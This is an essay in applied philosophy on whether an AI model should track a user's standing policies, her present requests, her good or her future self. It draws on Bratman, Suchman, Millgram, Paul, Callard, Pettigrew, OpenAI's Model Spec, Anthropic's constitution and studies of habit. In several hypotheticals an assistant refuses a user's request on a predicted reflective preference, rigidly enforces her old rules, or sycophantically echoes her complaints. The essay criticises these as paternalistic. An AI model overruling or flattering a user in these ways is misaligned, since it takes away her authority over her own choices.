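People do many things well with little reflection. Doris points out that people act kindly or callously out of habit, and perform skilled actions too quickly to supervise them, and that others rightly hold them responsible for both. Peter Railton has raised a more general worry about requiring a person to recognize a reason as a reason before it can guide her. If responding to a reason always takes a further act of recognition, responding to that recognition would seem to take another, and so on without end. At some point, people must be able to respond to reasons directly.

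Owens argues that even a considered choice can come from habit. In one of his examples, Sarah meets an author at a party and lets slip that she has read his book. He asks about a chapter she disliked. The truth will hurt him without improving his work, and it may damage her career. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him, tactfully, that she had some reservations. She chooses what to say, but she doesn't weigh the considerations or conclude that honesty is best on this occasion. Owens still counts her answer as free because she controls the habit, in that she would not act from it if she came to think that truthfulness had no value.

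A planning theorist might say that Sarah has an unspoken policy of telling the truth. Owens thinks her honesty is more like the daily walk than the lunchtime run, because it still makes sense at the party even if none of the reasons she ever had for telling the truth apply there. Bratman could instead treat her honesty as an ideal, and so as a quasi-policy, which would put his view close to Owens's.

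The classification would still affect what an assistant did for her. Suppose Sarah asks for help replying to the author by email the next morning. If the assistant has recorded her honesty as a policy she adopted for its good effects, it may point out that honesty will do no good here and offer her a kind lie. If it understands that she values being truthful, it will help her find a gentle way to tell him what she thinks.

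## People who live by improvising

Sarah's honesty at the party was a settled trait, but much of what people do is less settled. Some critics of planning theories describe how people act well without deciding much in advance. They disagree about what guides people in such cases, and so about what an assistant should track instead of policies.

### Plans and the photocopier

Around 1983, Xerox advertised a large photocopier by promising that users only had to press the green button. Customers complained that the machine was too complicated. Lucy Suchman, then a doctoral student in anthropology at the company's Palo Alto research centre, had one installed there and videotaped colleagues trying to use it. Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* that even scientists and engineers had trouble. She concluded that anyone using an unfamiliar machine, however technically skilled, has to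 work out what the instructions mean, and that better instructions would never remove that work entirely.

Meanwhile, her colleagues were building a computerized help system for the copier, based on a model then common in AI research, in which people act by carrying out plans. According to a summary of *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman's study of the copier, the system guessed the user's plan from the actions it could detect, then interpreted the user's later actions in light of that guess. But it could detect only actions that changed the state of the machine, not a puzzled look or a remark to a colleague, so after a wrong guess it could go on treating actions as steps in a plan the user didn't have.

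In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) contrasts the view behind this design with one on which people fit their actions to the situation as it develops. She compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can look at it, and a plan can be short because the person using it can see her actual circumstances. Suchman accepts that people make plans and refer to them, but says that a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there" (quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*). She sees it as a resource that people use while acting, not as something that controls what they do.

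Bratman could accept most of this, since he thinks plans are partial and leave the details for later. Those missing details are more of a problem for an assistant. Ruth's rule about running every day doesn't settle whether a slow walk on a stiff knee counts as a run. She can decide by trying the knee, but the assistant has only the rule and what she types. On Suchman's account, it should track her circumstances as well as her plan, and ask about them when they are unclear.

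The study was small in scope. Suchman calls it a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry, and it concerned people following instructions on a new machine rather than doing familiar work. Today's assistants can also discuss what a user is trying to do, which the copier's help system couldn't. Suchman nevertheless maintained in 2007 that her analysis applied to conversational interfaces. An assistant can learn more about a user's situation through conversation, but Ruth can tell it about her knee only if she thinks to mention it.

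Conversation also makes some errors harder to notice. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found advice in them. When one answer contradicted another, they assumed that the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper purpose. If an assistant misunderstands what Ruth is trying to do, she may likewise find a way to make its advice fit.

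### When the future is hard to plan for

The people at the copier had time to experiment and a job to return to. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, credits the philosopher Candace Vogler with noticing that planning works best in a managerial society, where other people's plans are fairly predictable and a person has resources to spare. Someone whose plans collapse whenever a small bill arrives may get little from making them.

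*Trapped in the Present* (Morton, 2024) collects descriptions of people who live by improvising. A worker in Kalofer, Bulgaria, reported working three days a week and not knowing whether the factory would shut down the next day. In the United States, a coffee shop worker may lose her shift at short notice because scheduling software recommends fewer staff when rain is forecast. These conditions make it hard to arrange childcare or attend college.

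In an earlier paper, Morton argued that such circumstances change how a person ought to reason. Her principle is that people should deliberate by norms that reliably achieve their ends, given their cognitive capacities, in the contexts they regularly face. Under severe scarcity, those norms may favour the short term. Sampson (2022) sets out this principle and then criticizes it in *Do the Standards of Rationality Depend on Resource Context?*

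Morton's example is Herb, who borrows money at very high interest every month. He could get out of debt if he claimed a tax credit, stopped buying lattes and avoided parking tickets. He knows this, and he would rather be out of debt. Morton agrees that it would be better for him not to buy the latte, but denies that buying it is irrational. The short-term reasoning behind the purchase usually serves him well, and he can't easily switch to another kind for one decision.

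Morton draws on experiments about scarcity. In one, researchers tested 464 sugarcane farmers in 54 Indian villages before the harvest, when they had little money, and again afterward. Before the harvest, the farmers solved fewer reasoning puzzles and did worse on a test of cognitive control. In another experiment, people played a video game in which they fired blueberries at targets. Players with fewer shots used each one more efficiently from the start, but they also borrowed more shots from later rounds, often to their own disadvantage.

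Sampson thinks these results fit a simpler explanation, that scarcity takes up the attention people need for careful thought and so makes them act irrationally. One can accept this explanation without blaming them. In other cases scarcity may change what people want. A player who sees that she can't win the game may reasonably decide just to do well in this round. Sampson also denies that switching to long-term reasoning is as hard as Morton's argument requires. Most poor people don't shoplift or sell drugs, although both could pay off quickly, and Sampson suggests they refrain because they see the long-term harm.

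A change of preference can't explain Herb, who still prefers to be out of debt. The point about shoplifting is not strong either, since someone may refrain from stealing simply because she thinks it is wrong. But Sampson is right that Morton's evidence doesn't establish how hard it is to switch. The farmers' results show that people think less well when money is short, which is compatible with either view. The game created scarcity only by rationing shots.

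Without resolving this dispute, an assistant could help Herb by preparing the tax claim, which would do some of the long-term work for him. Reminding him of a policy of getting out of debt would only tell him what he already knows. Morton notes that wealthy people who are too busy to think ahead can leave it to wealth managers. An assistant could do a little of this for people who can't afford a wealth manager, by tracking benefits, deadlines and shift changes.

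An assistant would need to be careful about inferring policies from what people who improvise do. If a worker never arranges anything more than two days ahead, her employer's scheduling software may be the reason. Morton raises the related problem of adaptive preferences, where people come to want only what their circumstances allow.

A person without plans can still have long-term aims. Vogler's objection to planning theories is that "not everyone can be management", and Morton replies that people also direct themselves towards the future by caring, striving and hoping. A father who practises the alphabet with his child is part of a project that will last for years, even if he can't say which evenings he will be home next week. An assistant should be able to remember that project without making a timetable for it.

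### Leaving one way of life for another

Morton's workers might make more plans if their lives were steadier. Millgram argues that people with steady lives also have to manage without policies at times, because people are "serial hyperspecializers". They specialize by learning the standards and methods of a niche, usually a social role, and can later learn those of another, whereas other species specialize by evolving different bodies. Life within a niche is stable enough for policies to be useful, but people often leave a niche for reasons they couldn't have foreseen.

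Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies are to accept his doctoral supervisor's advice, not to base life choices on outlandish rumours, and to keep politics out of career decisions. The professor then loses the right to hold an academic job or use the general post office, and he has to wear a gold star. His supervisor tells him that things are bound to improve. The stories he hears about the fate of "resettled" Jews sound like outlandish rumours. All three policies count against fleeing, and he could be killed if he keeps to them.

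If the professor drops his policies and leaves the country, he is surely thinking for himself. Yet none of his policies calls for this, so Bratman's model doesn't explain what makes the decision his own. He also can't revise them in light of his other policies, because none of those would prompt the change.

Millgram argues that a broader policy, such as stopping to rethink in an emergency, wouldn't be enough, because not everything that calls for rethinking is an emergency, and people can't always recognize one. Even if every possible situation has a policy that suits it, there may be no single policy that suits them all. He adds that AI researchers in the 1980s tried to produce intelligence from systems of rules and abandoned the approach. He concludes that a theory made up only of plans and policies is "no more than half" of a theory of agency.

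"Half" isn't a measurement, and a single extreme example can't show how often people need to abandon their policies. Millgram also gives ordinary examples, such as moving from school to college and then to a job, when people have to rework their goals almost from scratch. Bratman offers his account as only one model of self-government, so he could accept that people sometimes govern themselves in another way. The extreme example still matters for an assistant, because a person's policies can fail when they most need good advice.

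Millgram calls such people segmented agents. Each segment of their lives has its own governing policies and usually lasts at least several years. No further policy connects one segment to the next. People move on partly in response to signals such as boredom and frustration. They may say afterwards that they didn't really choose to leave, but Millgram thinks they may have been governing themselves well.

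On this account, an assistant should pay attention to how a person's life is going as well as to what she decided. If Ruth has been bored with her book for months, that could be a reason to reconsider it. But writers also get bored with books that they are later glad to have finished, and Millgram believes there can be no general rule for telling when a policy has failed in an unforeseen way. In "Bounded Agency" he also points out that people guided by feedback, who do more of whatever feels good, are vulnerable to addiction, because a drug can act directly on the feeling. An assistant that gave people more of whatever they responded to would have the same flaw.

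The assistant's memory could also cause trouble when someone changes her life. Millgram says that a new policy is weak at first and old habits are still strong, so people have to catch themselves and say that something is not their policy any more. He thinks a person can benefit from forgetting most of her former life. An assistant with ten years of notes about Ruth the writer would make forgetting harder unless she could retire all the notes at once.

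### What guides an improviser

Millgram admits that he has no complete account of what guides people between segments. David Velleman proposes that they are guided by a wish to make sense to themselves. In *Responses to Critics* (2014), Velleman describes someone who is crying uncontrollably, then gets hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. She now knows what she is crying about, and she continues partly because crying makes sense to her. He compares her to an actor improvising a part, except that the character is herself and the grief is real.

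In a 2009 review of *How We Get Along*, Velleman's book on the subject, Hazlett writes that this analogy "rings false". A hungry person's biting into a bagel makes sense, but she does it because she wants the bagel. Crediting her with a further aim of being intelligible gives her one thought too many. Tamar Schapiro objects that theatre audiences are not mainly interested in understanding the play. Velleman concedes that the analogy is imperfect, but says that audiences can lose themselves in a story only if they find the characters' behaviour intelligible.

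Velleman also holds that the drive to make sense of oneself is largely unconscious. This helps his theory explain the bagel example, because the person eating the bagel needn't be thinking about herself. It also makes the theory harder to test, since an unconscious aim that always led to the same action as hunger would be difficult to detect.

If Velleman is right, an assistant should track how a person understands herself, but this could make her more rigid, even though he describes people as improvisers. Hazlett observes that, on Velleman's theory, people have a reason not to change in ways that wouldn't make sense given how they see themselves now. If Ruth's assistant describes her as a solitary writer, joining a choir may seem out of character. Velleman allows that someone trying out a new way of life may have to pretend at first, so an assistant that followed his theory should leave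 room for behaviour that doesn't yet fit.

Bagley (2013), in *Improvisational Agency*, argues that people can improvise their values as well as their behaviour. One of his examples is Keith Richards's recollection of how the Rolling Stones made *Exile on Main Street*, starting with a basic riff and seeing what came of it. A musician may play a riff because it feels right, without being able to say what it expresses, since that depends partly on what she plays next.

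Bagley applies this to Sartre's young man, who had to choose between his mother and the Free French. The young man cares about both, but nothing in his life so far has required him to work out how much each matters. His values may therefore be vague in the way "bald" is, with borderline cases that no further information would settle. Bagley denies that the young man can settle the matter just by willing an answer, because then he could never choose wrongly. He makes the choice that seems right, and what he does afterwards helps determine what he valued. The choice can still fail, just as a riff can if the musician ignores it later or the performance turns into a mess.

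Bratman criticized the young man for deciding to stay and then deciding to go. On Bagley's view, the change might be part of working out what the young man values, although it might also lead to a mess. Bagley thinks his account is compatible with Bratman's, so an assistant that followed Bagley's account could still record commitments. It would treat some of them as unfinished and ask how a decision was turning out before asking whether the person was sticking to it.

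### People without a continuing story

Bagley's improviser still cares how her later choices fit with her earlier ones. Strawson, in *Against Narrativity*, argues that some people, whom he calls Episodic, have little interest in this. An Episodic person knows that she is the same human being throughout her life, but has little or no sense that the self she is now existed in the more distant past or will exist in the more distant future. A Diachronic person has this sense, whether or not she sees her life as a story.

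Galen Strawson describes himself as fairly Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up, but doesn't feel that this happened to the self he is now. Bad memory doesn't explain this, since the novelist John Updike had an excellent memory and still felt that he was always just beginning. Strawson also denies that Episodic people are irresponsible or cut off from their past. Their past shapes them the way practice shapes a musician's playing, even if the musician doesn't remember the practice sessions. In his own life, Strawson cares about how he is now.

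An Episodic person can still keep a calendar, because she knows she will be the one who has to go to the dentist. But she may not be much moved by hearing what she decided in January. If Ruth were Episodic, hearing that late dinners have been spoiling her sleep might help her more than hearing that she once made a rule against them. The assistant should track what she cares about now and whether the reasons for a rule still hold. Strawson thinks this temperament can vary with age, health and what a person is doing, so the assistant shouldn't label her as permanently Episodic.

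*Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that Strawson's argument rests on his report of his own experience, and that an Episodic life would lack integrity. Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson limits the theory that people need a narrative to have a self, but doesn't offer a real alternative. One accurate report would refute the claim that everybody experiences life as a story. But it couldn't show how many people are like Strawson, and the experiments Doris discusses are a reason to be cautious about anyone's account of their own mind.

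The objection about integrity depends on what integrity requires. Sarah could be truthful at every party because she values truthfulness now, without feeling connected to the earlier ones. A promise made ten years ago is harder, because an Episodic person has to treat it as binding without feeling that she made it. She may well do so, but Strawson's example of the musician doesn't explain how.

### Whether spontaneity is a policy

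A defender of Bratman might say that improvisers have a policy of being spontaneous, and some of them do. A woman who keeps her Saturdays free to do whatever appeals to her has a general intention about Saturdays. An assistant can help her keep it by not suggesting Saturday appointments.

An improviser's policy doesn't determine what she does on Saturday. She may go swimming because the weather is hot, or stay in because a friend has called with bad news, and an account of her day has to explain how she responds to such things. A policy of responding well to whatever happens would cover every case, but it wouldn't help her decide what a good response was.

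An assistant could also enforce a policy of spontaneity too strictly. If a user said she liked to keep her Saturdays open, and the assistant objected when she wanted to book a concert for a Saturday in March, she would have less freedom than before she mentioned the policy. Many people who improvise, including most of Morton's workers, did not choose to do so.

### A shift worker, a carer and an artist

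Suppose a shift worker, a carer and an artist all tell an assistant that they can't stick to plans. The shift worker wants to take an evening course and would happily plan her week around it, but her employer changes her hours at two days' notice. If the assistant reminded her about the classes she has missed, it would be treating her employer's decisions as her own lapses. She needs help finding a course with recorded classes or swapping a shift. If her hours were regular, she might welcome an assistant that held her to her policies.

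The carer looks after her father, who has dementia. Her commitment to him is firm, but she can't say in advance what it will require on a given afternoon. If she keeps Thursdays for herself and he falls ill on a Thursday, going to him doesn't necessarily mean she has abandoned the rule. But the rule may be all that protects her from exhaustion, so the assistant shouldn't drop it after she gives up a few Thursdays. The assistant should ask how she is as well as how he is, and help her find someone to sit with him.

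The artist has a quiet studio and as much time as she wants. She once told the assistant that she paints only in black and white, but this month she started mixing blue. She doesn't know yet whether this is a brief experiment or the end of the black and white pictures, and she wouldn't find out by keeping regular hours or having someone help her plan. If the assistant leaves colour out of its suggestions because of what she said before, it will make it harder for her to find out. It could instead keep a record of what she has tried, without deciding for her which of it is her style.

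## Rival targets: the present request, the person's good, and the person's future self

An assistant that sets aside what the artist once said about black and white could instead go by what she asks for today, what would be good for her, or what she might become if nobody settles the matter too early. Each of these alternatives to tracking her policies would lead Ruth's assistant to handle June differently.

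### Doing what the person now asks

On the simplest view, if Ruth asks for a message accepting the choir's invitation, the assistant should write it. The decision is hers, and she doesn't have to show that her reasons have changed since January, just as a customer doesn't have to explain to a waiter why she isn't having her usual.

The best argument for this view is that Ruth knows far more about her situation than the assistant does. If it asks her to justify herself whenever she departs from its notes, she has to make up for its ignorance every time she changes her mind. Many mistakes are also easy to undo. She can leave a choir after a month, for example. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a different reason for following people's instructions rather than a model's own view of the good, namely that the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

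This view doesn't require the assistant to take requests literally. If Ruth says "clear my Wednesday", she probably doesn't want it to cancel her mother's birthday dinner. The assistant should work out what she means now, without substituting what she meant in January or what it thinks she ought to mean.

But an assistant that followed this view strictly would write Ruth's midnight email giving up the book. Sycophancy makes this worse, because the assistant may have helped produce the request. If Ruth complains about the book for an hour and the assistant agrees each time, deferring to her request is less neutral than it looks.

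It can also be hard to decide which request to follow. Suppose Ruth had said in January, "Don't let me accept weekday invitations, even if I ask you to." If only her latest request counts, she can never get help against a temptation she sees coming. She would have given the January instruction so that it would outlast later ones, and letting a later request cancel it, as a new will cancels an old one, would deny her that option.

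### Serving the person's good

A friend who read the midnight email would probably tell Ruth to sleep on it, because the friend cares how her life goes. An assistant with the same aim would have grounds to question her policies as well as her requests. If the rule about invitations has left her lonely, keeping it may make her worse off, and so may asking for ideas for another evening alone. An assistant that aimed only to follow her rules or fulfill her requests would have no reason to mention this.

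Few people would want a company's model to decide what a good life is. Peter Railton proposed a standard based on what the person would want for themselves if fully informed. "Moral Realism" (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are what is good for him. For Ruth, the question is what she would want for herself if she knew the state of her knee, how the book would turn out and what Wednesdays with the choir would be like.

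The usual complaint against this view is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides someone's choice for her own good. But not every intervention is paternalistic. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. An assistant gives this second kind of help when it tells Ruth that running on an injured knee could make it worse.

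The complaint is fair when the assistant acts on its own guess about what Ruth would decide if she were fully informed, since nobody can consult that version of her. If the assistant refuses to write the acceptance because "on reflection" she would rather finish the book, it overrules her and claims her own authority for doing so. She would find it much harder to argue with a prediction of what she herself would think than with an assistant that openly disagreed with her.

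There may be no fact to predict. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that theories like Railton's require a person to appreciate all her possible lives from the inside, and that the outlook that comes with one life can prevent her from appreciating another. Someone who has spent twenty years writing alone may be unable to see what a singer values in rehearsals, and the singer may find the writer's evenings bleak. It isn't clear that one person could fully hold both outlooks and then advise the Ruth of June.

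### Leaving room for who the person may become

L. A. Paul builds a theory of choice around this problem. *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks some ordinary choices, such as having a first child, are similar. An experience can be both epistemically transformative, teaching a person something she could not have learned otherwise, and personally transformative, changing what she cares about most.

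On the standard theory of rational choice, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that someone facing a transformative experience can't assign these values by imagining how each life would feel, because she doesn't know what the new life is like. She also expects her preferences to change, and the theory has no rule for whether to use the old ones or the new ones. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to find out who she would become.

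Richard Pettigrew has replied that an unknown value is just one more thing to be uncertain about. A person can ask how other people found parenthood, work out how likely she is to react in each way, and average over the possibilities. An assistant could do this well, since it can gather far more reports than she can. Paul worries that she would then be living by statistics about other people rather than by her own view of her future. That worry is reasonable for parenthood, but it seems harmless to tell someone considering a choir that most beginners enjoyed it.

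Ruth can find out what joining a choir is like by going once, so it is not much like becoming a vampire. Giving up the book might be closer, if she has organized her adult life around being a writer. In either case, an assistant that took Paul's argument seriously would not tell her confidently which life she would prefer. It would suggest a trial if one is possible and otherwise admit that it doesn't know.

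Agnes Callard thinks Paul makes the change look too sudden. People rarely become parents or musicians through a single uninformed choice, and much of the change is gradual. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard studies people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which bores her now. Callard contrasts this student with the ambitious person, who already grasps the value of what she is after, such as money or fame.

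The student can't yet hear that the symphony is beautiful, so she can't give its beauty as her reason for listening. But if she listens only for a good grade, she isn't aspiring. Callard says that she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she grasps only dimly and relies on a stand-in for now. She may promise herself a treat for staying to the end, or want to impress a teacher she admires. She knows that these are not the real point, which her later self will be able to explain.

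This makes aspiration awkward for an assistant that tracks policies. An aspirant doesn't yet have a settled policy of valuing music that the assistant could serve, and her existing policies may count against taking the class. An assistant that follows requests may do little better, since on a tired evening she will probably ask for something easier to listen to. If Ruth told her assistant that she would like to become someone who sings, it could help by offering a stand-in reason to go, for instance that her friend will be there.

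But the new activity isn't always the better choice. Ruth may have been aspiring to be a novelist since January, in which case the choir is a distraction. If the assistant decides for her which aspiration counts, it chooses what she will become. Leaving room for new pursuits also has a drawback, because someone who keeps every evening free for them is unlikely to finish a book.

Pettigrew addresses the conflict between selves directly. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group who have to decide together. Each self assigns a value to each option, and the person takes a weighted average. With three selves, the value of an option *a* is

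V(*a*) = w₁u₁(*a*) + w₂u₂(*a*) + w₃u₃(*a*),

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the values that the past, present and future selves give it, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. When she is unsure how things will turn out, she also averages over the possibilities according to how likely she thinks they are. Past selves can have a claim to some weight, partly because the present self may be living off sacrifices they made.

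Suppose, with invented numbers out of ten, that Ruth's selves value her options as follows.

| | Joining the choir | Keeping Wednesdays for the book |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth in January | 2 | 8 |
| Ruth in June | 6 | 5 |
| Ruth a year later | 9 | 7 |

The figures in the bottom row belong, in a sense, to different people. Next year Ruth will be either a singer who is glad she joined or a writer who is fairly glad she didn't. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the choir scores 6.1 and the book 6.2, so she should stay at home. If she moves a tenth of the total weight from January to June, the choir scores 6.5 and the book 5.9, which favors joining.

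The method shows that the parties disagree about how much weight to give Ruth's preferences at different times. Someone who thinks Ruth should do what she wants in June gives June all the weight, while an assistant anchored to her past values gives it all to January. But the method doesn't choose the weights, and an assistant that chose them would be making Ruth's decision for her while appearing only to calculate. The method also requires a common scale, so that a nine from the singer means the same as a nine from the writer, and Pettigrew devotes much of the book to whether such comparisons make sense.

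Another danger, when an assistant can influence who a person becomes, is that the future self who is easiest to please may score highest. If regular chats with the assistant gradually made Ruth content with very little company, her contentment would count in favour of the chats.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Companies that make assistants have had to take some position on which target to serve, and neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution for Claude picks only one. The Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on 29 October 2026, is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training.

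The Model Spec starts from the present request. It ranks instructions in a chain of command, and *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on the revision, says OpenAI wants to keep as many of its own rules as possible at the lowest level, where context alone can override them. The company says it aims to give users as much discretion as possible and avoid being overprotective. Most of what a model remembers also ranks low. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a preference the model has inferred may never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one, and that the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. If the assistant had only guessed that Ruth likes to be alone, her request for an acceptance would take priority.

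OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* qualifies this by adding that models also need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the passage on the resulting tension. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" is "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's answer is close to Mill's warning at the bridge. The model may point out that the user could regret an angry email, or that a harder choice would better serve her "deeper commitments", but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". The mention of deeper commitments also makes room for something like Bratman's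 policies.

One of the Spec's examples is almost a policy-tracking case. A user once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and now he wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts placing the order straight away as a violation because it ignores the earlier request, and a flat refusal as another because it gives that request too much weight. In the approved reply, the model asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether he would like to wait a little before deciding.

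Asking looks right here, but this user had explicitly asked to be protected from himself. Ruth announced a rule about invitations and never asked anyone to enforce it, so the example doesn't settle whether her assistant should question her about the choir. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

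The aim of leaving room for a future self falls under human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. When a request conflicts with the user's stated wish to learn a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose between handing over the task and working on it together. That would suit Callard's music student. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should also encourage contact with other people, where this fits the user's goals, and avoid turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The condition about goals leaves open whether the model should encourage Ruth to see people, since her goal in January was to see fewer of them.

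Anthropic's constitution starts closer to the person's good. It warns that technology can serve people's "short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests", and it counts long-term wellbeing as part of helpfulness. It accepts the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. This applies Railton's idea more narrowly, to reliance, and the exception for people who want to improve allows for aspiration.

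The present request limits this concern for wellbeing. Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview. Anthropic also calls paternalism and moralizing disrespectful. How Ruth spends her Wednesdays is plainly up to her, so Claude should write the acceptance if she wants it, though Claude might mention the book to her. ChatGPT would probably do much the same under the Spec.

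The documents differ more in how they guide a model than in what they would have it do for Ruth. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. If a model breaks a rule against treating a prediction as a decision, users have a specific violation to complain about. A model that relies on character may cope better with a case no rule covers, but Ruth would find it harder to show that it had overstepped. Both documents describe aims, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

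### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about how far people live by policies. The less Ruth does, the more a record of her commitments will mislead an assistant. People who think the assistant should simply follow her requests don't need to settle this question, which is an advantage of their view.

It also matters whether explicit plans help the people who make them. An assistant that serves only Ruth's good has no reason to follow her policies for their own sake. But if people who write down their plans sleep better and finish more books, it would remind her of her plans about as often as an assistant that tracks her policies would. If explicit plans do little, or make people miserable when they fail, the two assistants will behave quite differently.

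The assistant may also influence Ruth's choices. A defender of policies can welcome reminders of her January rules as long as she finds them easy to ignore. But the reminders might make her keep the rules longer than she otherwise would. That effect would be worst for Callard's aspirant, who is trying to care about something her old rules left out. Following Ruth's present requests doesn't avoid the problem, because the assistant may have shaped those too.

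The positions differ most sharply over who may reopen a policy. If the assistant should do what Ruth now asks, she can reopen one whenever she likes by asking for something else. But if she turns the choir down in June, an assistant that only follows requests won't bring it up again unless she does. Bratman would also leave the decision to her, but he thinks she governs herself less well over time if she drops a plan without good reason. An assistant concerned with her good might raise the question uninvited. So might one concerned with who she could become, since an aspirant can't yet fully see what she is missing because of her old policies.

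## What studies show about living by explicit plans

An assistant that is meant to benefit Ruth should remind her of her plans only if plans help her, and a record of her policies is useful only if she has some. Psychologists have studied whether plans help people and whether people have policies, but they have rarely studied Bratman's kind of policy. Most of their evidence is about related things, such as habits, specific plans and instructions.

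### How much of daily life is habit

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students at Texas A&M University watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking, how often they had done it in the past month, and whether they usually did it in the same place. The researchers counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same location. In one study, 70 students kept the diary for a day and listed one behaviour at each chime, and 35% of the behaviours were habits. In another, 209 students kept it for two days and could list everything they were doing at once, and the figure was 43%.

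Students often thought about something else during habits. In the smaller study, their thoughts related to what they were doing during 40% of habitual behaviours and 70% of the others. In the larger study, the figures were 44% and 60%. The coding was lenient, so a student who thought about getting back in shape while eating counted as thinking about the meal. Students also felt less stress during habits, which fits Bratman's starting point that thinking everything through while acting is demanding.

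Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, report a similar figure of about 45% for diaries kept by students, whose routines may be unusual, and by people from the wider community. Quinn (2005), in *Habits Across the Lifespan*, found no overall relation between age and habit, because two features of people's lifestyles had opposite effects.

How often and where someone does something is only indirect evidence that she does it automatically. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked people about this directly in *How habitual is everyday life?*. Six times a day for a week, 105 people in Britain and Australia reported what they were doing and how habitual and intentional it was. The researchers distinguished starting an action out of habit from carrying it out by habit. For example, a commuter may get into the car without deciding to, or decide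 to drive and then change gear without thinking. People started 65% of their actions out of habit and carried out 88% by habit, and 76% of all their actions were in line with their intentions.

The 65% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures because the researchers defined habit differently. Both methods also rely on self-reports, and people can't easily observe their own inattention. Answering a prompt may even make them notice an action they would otherwise have done without thinking.

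The University of Surrey's press release *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) overstates the result, since most of the habitual behaviours were also what people meant to do. According to the release, 46% of behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with what the person intended. The news report *Life on autopilot* says that 17% of the 3,755 reports were of behaviour that was habitual but not intended.

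### What a habit shows about a policy

A high rate of habit doesn't show that people live without policies. Someone may run every day because of a policy or out of habit, and a policy that works may become a habit. Wood and colleagues note that people can begin repeating an action to reach a goal. On Wood and Neal's account, repeating it in the same setting leads them to associate the action with the setting, until the setting triggers it without the goal.

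But the figures don't show that people live by policies either. Someone who makes tea at four out of habit, and means to, intends to make this cup of tea but needn't have a policy about tea in general. Even the 17% of behaviours that were habitual and unintended are hard to interpret, because some may have broken a policy the person did have, such as keeping her phone out of the bedroom.

The diaries count against the idea that people consult their rules as they act, though Bratman's theory doesn't require that. They also show that an assistant would do badly if it treated every habit as a policy. Washing, dressing, sleeping and waking were among the students' most habitual activities, and few people would want an assistant to hold them to their usual way of brushing their teeth.

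Rebar and colleagues found that people were more likely to start exercise out of habit than to start other activities that way, but less likely to carry it out habitually. *Some habits are more work than others* reports that people use deliberate strategies even for established habits, and use more of them when the behaviour is complex. Ruth might put on her running shoes without thinking and still have to decide on a route, a pace, and whether her knee can handle a hill.

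### Policies people set for themselves

There is much less research on personal policies than on habits. In *I Don't versus I Can't*, Patrick and Hagtvedt studied how people refuse temptations. "I don't eat sweets" describes the speaker's own settled policy, whereas "I can't eat sweets" sounds like a restriction imposed by someone else. In one of their four studies, 120 students practised one of these phrases and were offered a snack as they left. Of those who practised "I don't", 64% chose a granola bar over a chocolate bar, compared with 39% of those who practised "I can't".

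The researchers also followed, for ten days, 30 women who had set themselves a health goal. Eight of the ten women using "I don't" kept going, compared with one of the ten using "I can't" and three of the ten who simply tried to say no. These groups are very small. The researchers supplied the phrases, so the results suggest that describing something as one's own policy can help, but they don't show how many people already have such policies.

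In *Making Consumption Decisions by following Personal Rules*, Amir, Lobel and Ariely argue that shoppers often apply rules instead of working out costs and benefits. They describe how Amazon customers who discovered that it was charging loyal buyers more angrily protested that no company should charge different people different prices. The customers may have been applying a rule, but the loyal ones also had an ordinary reason to object, since they were paying more.

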